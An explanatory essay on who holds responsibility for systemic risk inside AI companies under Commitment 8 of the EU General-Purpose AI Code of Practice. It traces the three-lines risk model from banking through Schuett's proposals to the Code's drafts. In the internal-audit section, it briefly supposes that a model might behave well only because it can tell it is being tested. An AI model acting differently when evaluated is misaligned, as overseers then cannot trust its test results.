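# Who Is Responsible for Systemic Risk Inside an AI Company: The Four Roles in the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice

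## The EU duties and the Code of Practice that spells them out

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of rules for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots and coding assistants, and place them on the European Union market. Independent experts wrote it at the request of the European Commission, which published the final text on 10 July 2025. Two of its three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to all such companies. The third and longest, on safety and security, applies only to those with the most capable models. Most of that chapter covers how to test the models and decide whether they are safe enough to release, but Commitment 8 covers the company itself. Its central provision, Measure 8.1, requires a company to settle who oversees its handling of large-scale risk, who owns the risk, who supports and monitors the work, and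 who gives assurance that the work is adequate.

The Code is based on the EU's AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024. Under the Act, a company that develops a general-purpose model and places it on the EU market is a provider. A provider that has signed the Code is a signatory.

### Which models, and which duties

Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different downstream products. Legislators added the rules for such models late in the negotiations and kept them separate from the rules for other AI systems, according to Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt's *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). A provider that offers its model in the EU has the same duties whether it is based in San Francisco or Paris. Every provider must draw up technical documentation,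 adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

Heavier duties apply to a smaller class, general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines systemic risk narrowly. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain, through the many companies that build on the model. Because this definition is abstract, the Code lists four concrete risks that every signatory has to examine: chemical, biological, radiological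 and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation of people.

Under Article 51, a model belongs to the class if technical evaluation shows high-impact capabilities or if the European Commission designates it, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. When deciding whether to designate a model, the Commission can consider factors such as capability evaluations, the number of users, scalability and the model's access to tools. In practice, classification often depends on a legal presumption that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion elementary calculations.

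The 10^25 threshold fits the definition a little awkwardly. The standard for "most advanced" rises as the field progresses, but the threshold stays the same, so a growing number of models can exceed it without being near the frontier. The Commission can amend the threshold for this reason, but it is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* page reproduces. In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University (CSET, 2025) counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it.

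Article 55(1) then gives the provider of such a model four further duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out in full:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art protocols and tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
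- to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, without undue delay;
- to protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

An amending regulation of July 2026 made many changes elsewhere in the Act but did not change these four duties, as a comparison with the consolidated wording in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* confirms. The duties are unusual internationally. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only the EU had a binding duty on model developers to evaluate their models. The sample did not include the United States or China.

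The duties are also brief in their wording. The phrase "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" gives providers very little detail about how deep the assessment must go or when a risk counts as mitigated. CSET fairly called the Act relatively vague on this point.

### The Code and its ten Commitments

The legislators meant codes of practice to fill that gap. Article 56 requires the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes that cover at least the obligations in Article 53, which apply to all providers, and those in Article 55. For the general-purpose Code, the Office appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of working groups. They wrote the successive drafts, and companies, civil society groups and academics commented on them. Nine of the experts, including Samwald and Bengio, are credited with writing the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice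 for General-Purpose AI Models*. The fourth working group, chaired by Marietje Schaake with Anka Reuel and Markus Anderljung as vice-chairs, covered internal risk management and governance, the field to which Commitment 8 belongs.

Signing the Code is voluntary. A provider that doesn't sign is still bound by Article 55 and must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means. The same timetable applies to signatories and non-signatories. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, and models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

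Each Commitment in the text states a promise, and its Measures describe how to keep it. The Safety and Security chapter has ten Commitments, which vice-chair Zacherl (2025) presents together in *Code of Practice*, an unofficial online edition. A signatory first writes a Safety and Security Framework describing how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk (Commitment 1). For each model, it identifies the systemic risks (2), analyses them (3) and decides whether they are acceptable (4). It keeps them acceptable through safety mitigations (5) and security against theft and unauthorised release (6). Before releasing the model, it sends the AI Office a Model Report with its reasoning (7). It also allocates responsibility for all this inside the company (8), tracks and reports serious incidents (9), and keeps records, publishing summaries where necessary to assess or mitigate the risks (10).

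Commitment 8 has three parts. Measure 8.1 concerns clear responsibilities at every level of the organisation. Measure 8.2 concerns the resources of the people who hold them: staff, money, computing power, and access to information. Measure 8.3 concerns risk culture, for instance whether employees can challenge a decision about systemic risk, or report a concern to the authorities, without suffering for it. In their glossary, Samwald and colleagues class the whole Commitment as a "governance mitigation", a means of reducing risk alongside the safety and security mitigations.

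Commitment 1 requires each signatory to describe in its Framework how it has divided responsibility for systemic risk. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the Framework.

### Where the internal division comes from

Article 55(1) places its four duties on "providers" and does not say who inside the company must carry them out. It does not mention boards, executives or auditors. One head of research could train the models, run the risk assessments, judge the results and approve the release without breaching the article's wording, provided the assessments and safeguards were good enough.

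The division therefore comes from the Code, which cites two legal bases for Commitment 8, Article 55(1) and recital 114. The recital is the closest the Act comes to the subject. It mentions accountability and governance processes as one example of what a provider's risk-management policies might contain, but recitals help to interpret a law and impose no duties of their own. The Code adds the sensible inference that a company can hardly assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously unless particular people in it are responsible for doing so. A provider outside the Code can still argue that it meets Article 55 with a quite different structure.

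The drafters chose the term "management body" to assign responsibility in companies from many legal systems. Their glossary defines it as a corporate organ, appointed under national law, with an executive and a supervisory function. The body sets the company's strategy and objectives and runs the business from day to day, and it also oversees and monitors the executives' decisions. National law determines whether the two functions belong to different people within one body or to separate parts of it.

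An Irish company, for example, has one tier, a single board on which executive directors, such as the chief executive, can sit beside non-executive directors who do not run the business. The supervisory function lies mainly with the non-executives. A German stock corporation has two tiers. The management board (*Vorstand*) runs the company, and a separate supervisory board (*Aufsichtsrat*) appoints and monitors the management board's members. Nobody may sit on both boards at once. If the Code assigns a task to a committee of the management body "in its supervisory function", this would normally mean a committee of non-executive directors in the Irish company and a committee of the *Aufsichtsrat* in the German one.

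The definition fits American corporations less well, because most of their senior executives do not sit on the board. On a strict reading, a head of research who is not a director does not belong to an organ "appointed pursuant to national law". Yet Measure 8.1 lists the Head of Research and the Chief Risk Officer as examples of members of the management body in its executive function. The term is evidently meant to cover top executives, whatever their formal position.

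### How much the Code weighs in law

Commentators have disagreed about whether a provider that signs the Code gains a "presumption of conformity", a term from EU product regulation. When a text carries that presumption, a company that follows it counts as compliant with the underlying law, and an authority that thinks otherwise has to show why. CSET wrote in July 2025 that the Code offers this presumption, and called it a strong incentive to sign. The opposing view is that only harmonised standards carry it. European standardisation organisations draw up these technical standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission had not requested one for the Article 55 duties when the Code appeared.

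The wording of the Act favours the second view. Article 40 attaches the presumption to harmonised standards and does not mention codes of practice. Under Article 55(2), providers "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard exists, but the presumption of conformity applies only to providers that comply with such a standard, so far as it covers the obligation in question. The legislators could have extended the presumption to codes in the same provision and did not. The Code supports this reading. Its statement of objectives describes it as a guide for demonstrating compliance and adds that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

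The original Article 56(6), reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allowed the Commission to approve a code by implementing act, a form of binding secondary legislation, and give it "general validity within the Union". CSET expected the Commission to do so, but the paragraph contained no presumption of conformity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the European Parliament and Council's amending regulation of July 2026, replaced the paragraph and removed this power. The Commission now assesses whether a code covers the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 and publishes the result. In its assessment, it takes utmost account of the opinion of the AI Board, which represents the member states. The legislators explained in recital 41 that codes of practice have "limited legal effect, and in particular do not grant a presumption of conformity".

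The recital agrees with the articles, and it could not have removed a presumption if they had granted one. Article 55(2) had the same wording when CSET was writing, so CSET was wrong about the law. It was more accurate about the practical advantages, which it described as less administrative work, more legal certainty and more trust. A signatory can point to a text that the authorities have already examined, while a provider outside the Code has to build its own case from the beginning.

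The amendment removed the procedure for approving codes of practice by implementing act, but Article 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code. The word now almost certainly means a code that has passed the adequacy assessment. Recital 41 supports this reading, since it states that providers should be able to rely on codes "assessed as adequate". (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently a slip for 55(2).) The general-purpose Code passed its assessment on 1 August 2025.

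An exemplary division of responsibilities under Commitment 8 is good evidence that a signatory complies with Article 55, but it does not rule out a finding of non-compliance, because the AI Office could still find that the risk assessments themselves were poor. Under Measure 8.1, signatories that adopt a listed set of arrangements are presumed to have fulfilled that Measure, but the presumption does not extend beyond it.

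## The three-lines model before AI, to 2020

Measure 8.1 builds on the three-lines model, which banks have used for about 25 years. The model divides a company's work on risk among three groups. The first line, the staff who run the business, takes and manages risks. The second line, specialists in risk or compliance, supports and challenges those staff. The third line, internal auditors, examines the company's own processes and tells the board whether the first two lines are doing their jobs.

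### From bank practice to a general model

Nobody is sure where the model came from. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), which is mainly about how AI companies could use the model, reports theories that it came from the military, sport or quality control. It probably took shape in the late 1990s or early 2000s. The earliest explicit mentions Schuett found date from 2003, and one of them is in a report by the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator. The report described an approach many firms had already adopted, according to *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026), a commentary by the risk-software company Protecht.

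The financial crisis of 2007–2008 made the model popular. Widespread failures of risk management had contributed to the crisis, and regulators began to recommend the three lines as part of their response. In 2010, two European associations, one for risk managers and one for internal auditors, included the model in guidance on an EU company law directive. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international association, adapted the diagram from that guidance for a January 2013 position paper, which became the standard version of the model. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, referred to the model in its 2015 corporate governance principles.

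By then the model had spread well beyond banks. Schuett cites a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, in which 75% said their organisation followed the IIA's version. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said they had implemented it, including 96% of those at financial institutions. These figures probably overstate the model's adoption slightly, because both surveys questioned internal auditors, whose association promotes it, and the larger survey excluded respondents who were not familiar with it.

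### One loan, three lines

Suppose a furniture maker asks a bank for €5 million to build a second factory. A lender in the bank's corporate business studies the company's accounts and order book, proposes an interest rate and recommends the loan. The lender and the lender's managers own the risk. They have to judge whether the company can repay, follow the bank's lending procedures, watch the loan over its life and act if the company misses a payment. They also have to correct the procedures if they prove faulty. *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions* (Arndorfer and Minto, 2015) gives the reason for starting here: people who handle transactions every day know the workflow and can spot a weakness early.

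The bank's risk function also reviews the loan. It has already set limits on how much the bank may lend to one borrower or one industry, and it has tested the model that turns a company's accounts into a credit rating. When the application arrives, a risk analyst asks whether the lender's sales forecast is too optimistic and whether the bank already has too many loans to firms that depend on house-building. The analyst might persuade the lender to offer €3 million instead, or send the case to a senior committee. The lender remains responsible for the loan and, if the furniture maker defaults, cannot use the risk function's lack of objection as an excuse.

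Internal auditors do not take part in the decision. Perhaps a year later, they review a sample of loans that includes this one. They check whether the lender followed the procedures, whether the limits made sense, and whether the analyst really challenged the decision or just signed a form. They report their findings to senior management and to the board, often through its audit committee. Auditors cannot look at everything, so they choose what to audit based on a risk assessment that they carry out at least once a year. A badly run lending desk that looks safe on paper could therefore go unaudited for a long time.

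The analyst and the auditor both check other people's work, but only the auditor is outside management. The risk function helps design the lending controls, so it is a poor judge of whether they work. The IIA's *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) states that risk and compliance departments have some independence from the business but, as management functions, cannot offer the board "truly independent analyses". The auditors designed none of the controls and approved none of the loans, so they are free to report failures by both the lender and the risk function.

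In the 2013 version, the IIA treated the board and senior management as the parties that the three lines serve, not as lines themselves. They were responsible for setting objectives and making sure that the organisation applied the model. The IIA thought that every organisation, whatever its size, should have all three lines in some form, and that risk management was normally strongest when they were separate. A small organisation could combine some of them in exceptional cases, provided that the board knew and understood the effect.

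### What the IIA changed in 2020

On 20 July 2020 the IIA announced a revision of the model that dropped the word "defence" from its name. The IIA (2020) explained that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defensive moves. The furniture loan shows why the old name was misleading, since a bank could avoid all defaults by making no loans, but it would then have no business.

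A more important change concerned the board. The first two of the revised model's six principles set out the role of the "governing body", which answers to stakeholders for the organisation, delegates authority and resources to management, and establishes and oversees an independent internal audit function. It also decides how much risk the organisation is willing to take. With the board included, the three-lines model has described four internal roles since 2020. The IIA conceded in a footnote that the board's roles "logically" form a line of their own, and that it had kept the old numbering only to avoid confusion.

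The meaning of "oversight" also changed. In 2013 the functions that "oversee risks" were the risk and compliance departments. In the 2020 text, oversight is the board's job, as it is in the Code.

The IIA relaxed the boundary between the business and the risk function. First- and second-line roles "may be blended or separated", and the lines now stand for roles that one department, or even one person, can combine. The bank's credit analyst could sit in the lending team, and in a very small bank the head of lending might also write the lending limits. The IIA also allowed for more separation, with a chief risk officer who reports directly to the board, as some regulators require of banks. In its view, though, second-line work is never fully independent of management, whoever the chief risk officer reports to, because it feeds into management's decisions.

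Internal audit kept its independence, which became a separate principle. Principle 5 bases it on three conditions: accountability to the board; unfettered access to people, resources and data; and freedom from bias or interference in planning and carrying out audits. The board hires and fires the head of internal audit, approves the audit plan and its budget, and can meet the head of audit without management present. Auditors make no management decisions and give no assurance on activities they run or have recently run. If the head of audit also takes charge of compliance, a qualified third party has to audit compliance.

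On that last point the 2020 version is stricter than the 2013 one. In 2013 the IIA asked auditors with such a double role to explain its impact to the board and senior management, and suggested that the organisation consider separating the jobs later. The revision therefore loosened the separation between those who take risks and those who challenge them, but tightened the separation between audit and other roles.

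The IIA has revised the text twice since. In September 2024 it aligned the wording with its new professional standards, keeping the six principles but defining assurance more exactly. The 2020 text had called assurance "independent confirmation and confidence". The 2024 text defines it as a statement intended to increase stakeholders' confidence in an organisation's governance and risk management, when compared with established criteria. An auditor who follows this definition needs criteria to judge against as well as independence.

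On 8 July 2026 a new Statement of Position replaced the paper. According to the IIA's *Statements of Position* page, it is addressed primarily to boards and puts more weight on coordination among the lines. It also reaffirms that a head of audit who takes on second-line work needs safeguards for the audit function's independence. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, finds that the core structure has survived. Protecht's reviewer sees no material difference from 2020, but adds that an uncharitable reader could take the statement and a companion paper on enterprise risk management as a bid by auditors for work that risk functions now do. When the Code came out in July 2025, the current version was still the 2020 model in its 2024 wording.

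### Critics and defenders

The harshest public criticism came from the British Parliament. In 2012, after the scandal over the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, it set up the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, with members from both houses. The commission's *Changing banking for good* (2013) found that many banks had adopted the three lines with the active encouragement of regulators, and that the system appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It also found that responsibilities had become blurred and accountability diluted, that staff in risk, compliance and internal audit lacked the status to challenge the front line, and that much of the system had turned into box-ticking.

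This could happen to the furniture loan. Only the lender brings in revenue, so if the analyst objects and the lender's manager insists, the analyst may give way, and the file will still record a challenge. If the loan then goes bad, each of the three departments can blame the others. The Parliamentary Commission called this excuse "the Murder on the Orient Express defence" after hearing senior executives argue that everyone had been party to a decision and so nobody in particular was to blame.

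The Parliamentary Commission's main remedy was to assign each key responsibility in a bank to one named senior person, who would remain responsible even after delegating the work or taking the decision in a committee. It also wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and much stronger protection for their independence. In March 2016, UK banks became subject to a regime that made senior managers individually responsible. These changes kept risk and audit as separate functions. The Commission wanted those functions to have more power, so its complaint was less about the division of labour than about the weakness of the people doing the checking.

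Defenders of the model largely agree, with a different emphasis. Daisley, McGuire and colleagues, in *Whose Line Is It Anyway?*, a note from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, argue that its foundations are sound and that banks got poor results because they adopted it half-heartedly. This is plausible for banks where the risk staff were too junior to be heard, but a defender can blame any failure on poor adoption. And if most banks adopt a model half-heartedly, that counts against the model, at least as a practical guide.

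Arndorfer and Minto, whose paper the Bank for International Settlements published, were more specific about what goes wrong. They identified four weaknesses and illustrated them with two banks, Société Générale and UBS:

- Banks paid risk-takers for profit much more than for control. While UBS was building up its positions in US mortgage securities, the information reached top management only in general reports that watered down the true exposure.
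- Risk functions reported to the board on paper but dealt with senior management from day to day, and over time they could come to share the views of the people they were supposed to check.
- Risk staff often lacked the skill and seniority to press a challenge. At Société Générale, the trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorised positions for more than a year. The back office and risk control departments made repeated inquiries, Kerviel gave untruthful answers, and nobody pushed hard enough.
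- Internal audit depended on the auditors' own judgement and speed. Auditors at UBS did examine the critical mortgage desk and did find weaknesses in its controls, but they took months to finish the report.

The Kerviel case is the most troubling for the model, because the second line was in place and noticed something odd. It knew enough to ask questions but lacked the confidence or authority to reject the answers. Schuett reports a related worry from earlier research, that a risk function may not realise it sees only what the business chooses to show it.

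Arndorfer and Minto proposed a fourth line made up of external auditors and banking supervisors, who would share information with internal audit in a "triangular" relationship. They warned that poor information flows among the three could create new problems, and that extra disclosure duties could lead some of them to change their behaviour for the worse. Other researchers whom Schuett cites objected that more lines would over-complicate the model and that neither firms nor regulators wanted structural change. The IIA did not adopt the fourth line. Its 2020 diagram shows external assurance providers beside the organisation, outside the numbered lines.

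The Parliamentary Commission's findings are a better objection to a fourth line than its complexity. The Commission concluded that external auditors had failed to expose the risks building up on banks' balance sheets, and that banks had in effect outsourced responsibility for compliance to their regulators. External auditors and supervisors, who would form the fourth line, had therefore both performed badly in the same crisis, and making supervisors part of a bank's internal control system might encourage the bank to rely on them even more. A fourth line would also do little about the first weakness on the list, the way banks pay their traders.

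Practitioners' complaints are more mundane. In *The 3 Lines Model* (2023), the Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body that develops standards for wholesale markets, reviewed a decade of experience with the model. It called the model "a force for good" but listed siloed knowledge, disputes over who was accountable, and duplicated work as difficulties that had come with it. Some large firms had added a control office, known as line 1.5 or 1B, between the business and the risk function. The FMSB advised care with such split lines because they can dilute responsibility. More broadly, it recommended that firms use the model to examine how they handle risk and stop maintaining it as a structure for its own sake.

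Banks have put a lot of effort into that maintenance. *The three lines of defence*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reports that banks revise the model almost constantly and that the first line is costly and top-heavy. It names HSBC, Deutsche Bank and Santander among the many banks that have changed their frameworks. A senior risk manager at a large US bank was still fairly positive, putting progress towards a mature model at about 80%, up from 30% three or four years earlier.

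The dispute over ownership has continued despite these changes. FMSB's *Non-Financial Risk* (2026), which covers risks such as technology failures and misconduct, found that firms often spread responsibility across all three lines, with limited clarity about who owns a risk from end to end. This lack of clarity tends to become apparent when something fails. The paper observed that more effective firms give ownership to the decision-makers closest to where the risk arises and have second-line experts challenge them. The IIA recommended the same arrangement in 2013, so the difficulty appears to be getting firms to adopt it.

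### Does it reduce risk?

Many companies use the three-lines model, but it has had little testing. Schuett looked for research on whether the model reduces risk to an acceptable level, keeps boards informed about key risks or improves compliance with risk regulation, and found no high-quality studies. The closest was a study of the 500 largest companies in Denmark, in which firms that followed first- and second-line practices more closely also had better financial results. However, better financial results do not mean lower risk, and in a boom they can be a sign of higher risk.

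There is more evidence for internal audit. One survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and non-audited business units within the same company. Managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. This design removes many differences between firms, but the sample is small and the survey measured perceived risk. Other studies that Schuett cites link internal audit to stronger internal controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud.

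The best-known research on separate risk functions concerns American banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at large US bank holding companies. The index included measures such as whether a bank had a chief risk officer and how that officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and lower tail risk during it, meaning less exposure to rare and very large losses. The result supports the Parliamentary Commission's view that status matters, because relative pay is a reasonable sign of whether colleagues have to listen to a risk officer.

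A study like this cannot establish that the risk function caused the difference. Banks choose how much power to give their risk officers, and a cautious board may both appoint a strong risk officer and approve less risk-taking. The index also combines strength with independence, so it cannot show how much of the benefit comes from keeping the risk function separate from the business. The IIA relaxed its position on that separation in 2020. Ellul and Yerramilli also did not compare banks that used the three lines with banks that did not.

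Better evidence will be hard to get. Schuett points out that researchers can hardly assign organisational structures to companies at random. The model is also so adaptable that two firms may mean quite different things by it. Past scandals and the model's popularity are both weak evidence for or against it, because the firms in the scandals may have implemented it badly and firms that adopt it may be following habit.

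The bank research is also of limited use for studying harm to the public, because tail risk and bad loans measure what a bank stands to lose rather than what its customers lose. British banks sold unsuitable payment protection insurance on a large scale for years while ignoring warnings from consumer groups, regulators and members of Parliament. A risk function could have protected a bank's balance sheet perfectly and still allowed all of those sales.

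## From proposals for AI companies to drafts of the Code, 2022 to spring 2025

Banks had used the three lines mainly to protect themselves from losses. In 2022, Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, proposed that AI companies use them to protect individuals and society, and worked out who would belong to each line at a company that builds advanced AI. Judging by public documents, neither the big technology companies nor research labs such as OpenAI and DeepMind had adopted the model at the time. The big companies had internal auditors, and most had a risk team, but those teams dealt mostly with threats to the business, such as lawsuits and bad publicity.

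### The three lines at an AI company

In Schuett's scheme, the people who build models and products form the first line. The lowest level of responsibility belongs to the senior researcher who leads a project at a research lab, or to the manager of an AI product, or of the AI component in a larger product, at a big technology company. Managers of broader areas come next, followed by an executive such as the chief technology officer or the chief scientific officer. Schuett advised against sharing the top job between executives, because that can dilute responsibility. First-line staff would identify and estimate risks, reduce them (for example by restricting access to a model) and report the results to the board.

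The second line consists mainly of the risk management team and the legal and compliance team. They write policies, supply expertise that researchers lack, and challenge the first line's work. One person, the chief risk officer, is accountable for the process. Lawyers belong to the second line only while they advise. If they are responsible for making sure the company complies, they are part of the first line. Schuett thought a big company should widen the duties of its existing risk team, because a separate team for AI risk could blur responsibility. A lab without a risk team could set one up or give the work to people in other teams.

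Many AI companies also have technical safety, ethics and policy teams. Schuett thought that these teams should arguably not serve as the second line, because they rarely saw themselves as responsible for risk management. This is the least convincing part of the scheme. A safety team probably understands a model's dangers better than a risk department that has spent years on litigation, and Schuett himself suggested workshops to prepare such teams for a wider role.

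Internal auditors, as the third line, would also check whether the company had implemented the three lines. They could audit a model or a policy themselves, commission outsiders to do it, or bring in a red team (testers who look for ways to misuse a model). Big technology companies could assign some of their existing auditors to AI. Research labs usually had no auditors and would have to give at least one person the job. An independent ethics board could share the work.

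Schuett expected the scheme to close the gaps that arise when nobody is responsible for a diffuse risk, when two teams each assume the other is handling it, or when the person in charge lacks the time or expertise. Suppose one team tests whether a model can help with cyber attacks, and another builds the filters that block such requests in the company's chatbot. If a business customer then gets access to the model without the filters, each team may believe that the other has approved this. In Schuett's scheme, one executive owns the risk, the risk team should ask about it, and the auditors may notice it if everyone else has missed it.

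Schuett had little evidence that such gaps cause real harm. He pointed to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures that includes cases classed as moderate or severe. He thought it plausible that gaps had contributed to some of them, but admitted this was speculative. He was more confident that auditors would find practices that look good on paper but do not work, and that they would give part-time directors a source of information other than the executives those directors supervise.

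Schuett also conceded that his argument was theoretical and that even good evidence from other industries might not carry over, because AI companies focus unusually heavily on research and their technology creates broader risks. He acknowledged that auditors in those industries had a reputation for intervening too late and siding with management, and that able and willing staff were as necessary as the structure. He doubted some of the benefits a company might hope for, such as easier hiring, and thought most outsiders would not notice whether it used the model.

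### The case for internal auditors

*Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023, revised October 2024) covers the third line in more depth. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. As far as Schuett could tell from public information, they had no board risk committee, no chief risk officer, no internal audit function and no version of the three lines. The claim about internal audit fits OpenAI and Anthropic better than Google DeepMind, because DeepMind's parent company, Alphabet, did have internal auditors, according to his earlier paper. Those auditors may not have examined the risks of AI to society, however.

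Engineers who test their own company's model do not count as internal auditors because they are not independent of management. The chief risk officer reports to the board on how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable those reports are.

At a frontier AI company, much of this work would concern model evaluations, the tests for dangerous capabilities. Auditors could ask whether the company had skipped an important test and whether laboratory results predict real-world behaviour. They could sit in on discussions of the results and challenge developers who play down bad ones. Auditors with enough technical skill could also test whether a model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested.

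Auditors could also check whether a company follows its own safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each published one, with a commitment to pause development or deployment if safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. A pause would be extremely costly, so the people involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Schuett suggested that auditors attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was following its framework or just ticking boxes. This is probably his strongest example, because the pressure on the first line is obvious and the auditor has a written commitment to check against.

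Schuett argued that internal audit would benefit the board too. In 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and some board members later had to resign. They reportedly felt that Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett treated the episode as a warning about boards that depend on executives for information, but did not claim that auditors would have changed the outcome. He also proposed internal audit as a contact point for whistleblowers, so that an engineer could report a dangerous model outside the management chain without sending confidential details outside the company. He acknowledged that auditors do not typically do this.

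The main drawback of internal audit is that it can delay a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further changes before it released GPT-4. Schuett thought it plausible that auditors would have found flaws in some of the assessment methods, and that correcting them could have taken additional weeks or months. He argued that such a delay can be in a company's own interest, and cited the $100 billion fall in Alphabet's market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. The comparison is weak because internal auditors check how a company manages risk, and they probably would not have caught a few wrong answers in a demonstration.

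Schuett named two further limitations. Senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, so a company also needs outside auditors and testers. And few people know both AI and auditing.

Schuett adapted the conditions for a successful internal audit from research on information technology audits. Auditors need a method, a clear scope, enough time, support from senior managers, honest and prompt answers from the teams they examine, and the capacity to adapt when the company reorganises. No internal audit method for frontier AI existed, and it was hard to write one while good practice in AI safety was still unsettled. This is a serious problem for assurance, because the IIA has defined it since 2024 as a comparison with established criteria. An auditor could check whether a company followed its framework, but had much less basis for judging whether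 the framework was good.

Schuett did not want to rely on companies to set up audit functions voluntarily. The AI Act contained no rules on internal audit, but he noted that the Code of Practice might include some.

### Responsibility in the three drafts

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) followed in November and did not mention internal audit. Under its Measure 15, "Systemic risk ownership", signatories would allocate responsibility and resources at executive level for addressing systemic risk, and at board level for overseeing it, for example by establishing a risk committee. The drafters used the firm verb "will" but gave almost no detail. A lab could have met the Measure by putting its head of research in charge of risk and forming a board committee, without any risk specialists or auditors. The drafters asked readers whether the rules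 should depend on a provider's size and whether to add more examples.

The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) added the three lines a month later. Commitment 14 required signatories to divide responsibility among three groups: staff whose core business could produce systemic risk; those who oversee, implement and support risk assessment and mitigation; and those who provide independent assurance. The groups matched the three lines in order, except that the second combined the board's oversight with the specialists' support.

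The detail was in "potential key performance indicators", examples of how a signatory could show that it was keeping the Commitment. Two of them cited the IIA's model. A large provider would appoint a chief risk officer with a well-staffed risk function. Some members of its supervisory function, such as an audit or risk committee, would oversee systemic risk, and internal auditors would report directly to them. A small provider would need only a named executive and some members of the supervisory function responsible for oversight. Another indicator entitled the overseers to at least all the information that the company documented for the AI Office.

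According to the drafters' notes, stakeholders had asked for stronger oversight, including internal audit. They had also asked for language that suited different company structures, so the drafters adopted the term "management body", already used in the EU's Digital Services Act. The Commitment bound signatories, but the indicators were only examples, and the drafters encouraged a healthy risk culture but did not require it.

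The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, was the first to name all four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Under Measure II.10.1, signatories "shall" define them clearly and allocate them, as appropriate, across five levels:

- the management body in its supervisory function, or another independent body such as a council;
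- the management body in its management function, which the final Code calls the executive function;
- operational teams;
- internal assurance providers, where available;
- external assurance providers, where available.

The drafters replaced the performance indicators with a presumption that a signatory could benefit from in two ways. One way was to adopt a full set of arrangements, which assigned oversight to a board committee and ownership to executives such as the head of research or product. Support and monitoring went to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who could not also run research or product development. Assurance went to an internal audit function, which had to be independent of the executives and follow the profession's best practices. Small and medium-sized enterprises had simpler versions of most of these arrangements.

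The other way was to follow any one of four existing texts: two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), part of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), or the IIA's Three Lines Model. These are not equivalent. Schuett had pointed out that the NIST framework does not mention internal audit, so a large developer could have followed the relevant part of it, had no internal auditors, and still benefited from the presumption. The word "shall" was firmer than any wording in the December draft, but the demanding details were still optional.

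Taken together, the arrangements closely resemble Schuett's 2022 scheme. Both give ownership to the executives in charge of research and products, with operational managers below them in a "cascading responsibility structure", and both give the supporting role to a chief risk officer. Schuett also had links to both vice-chairs of the working group on governance. Markus Anderljung had commented on his 2022 paper, and Anka Reuel had written a paper with him on AI ethics boards. Measure II.10.1 cites the IIA, not Schuett, and some of the resemblance may be due to Schuett's own use of the IIA's work, but the shared phrase suggests that the drafters also knew his version.

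### The neighbouring commitments and the consultations

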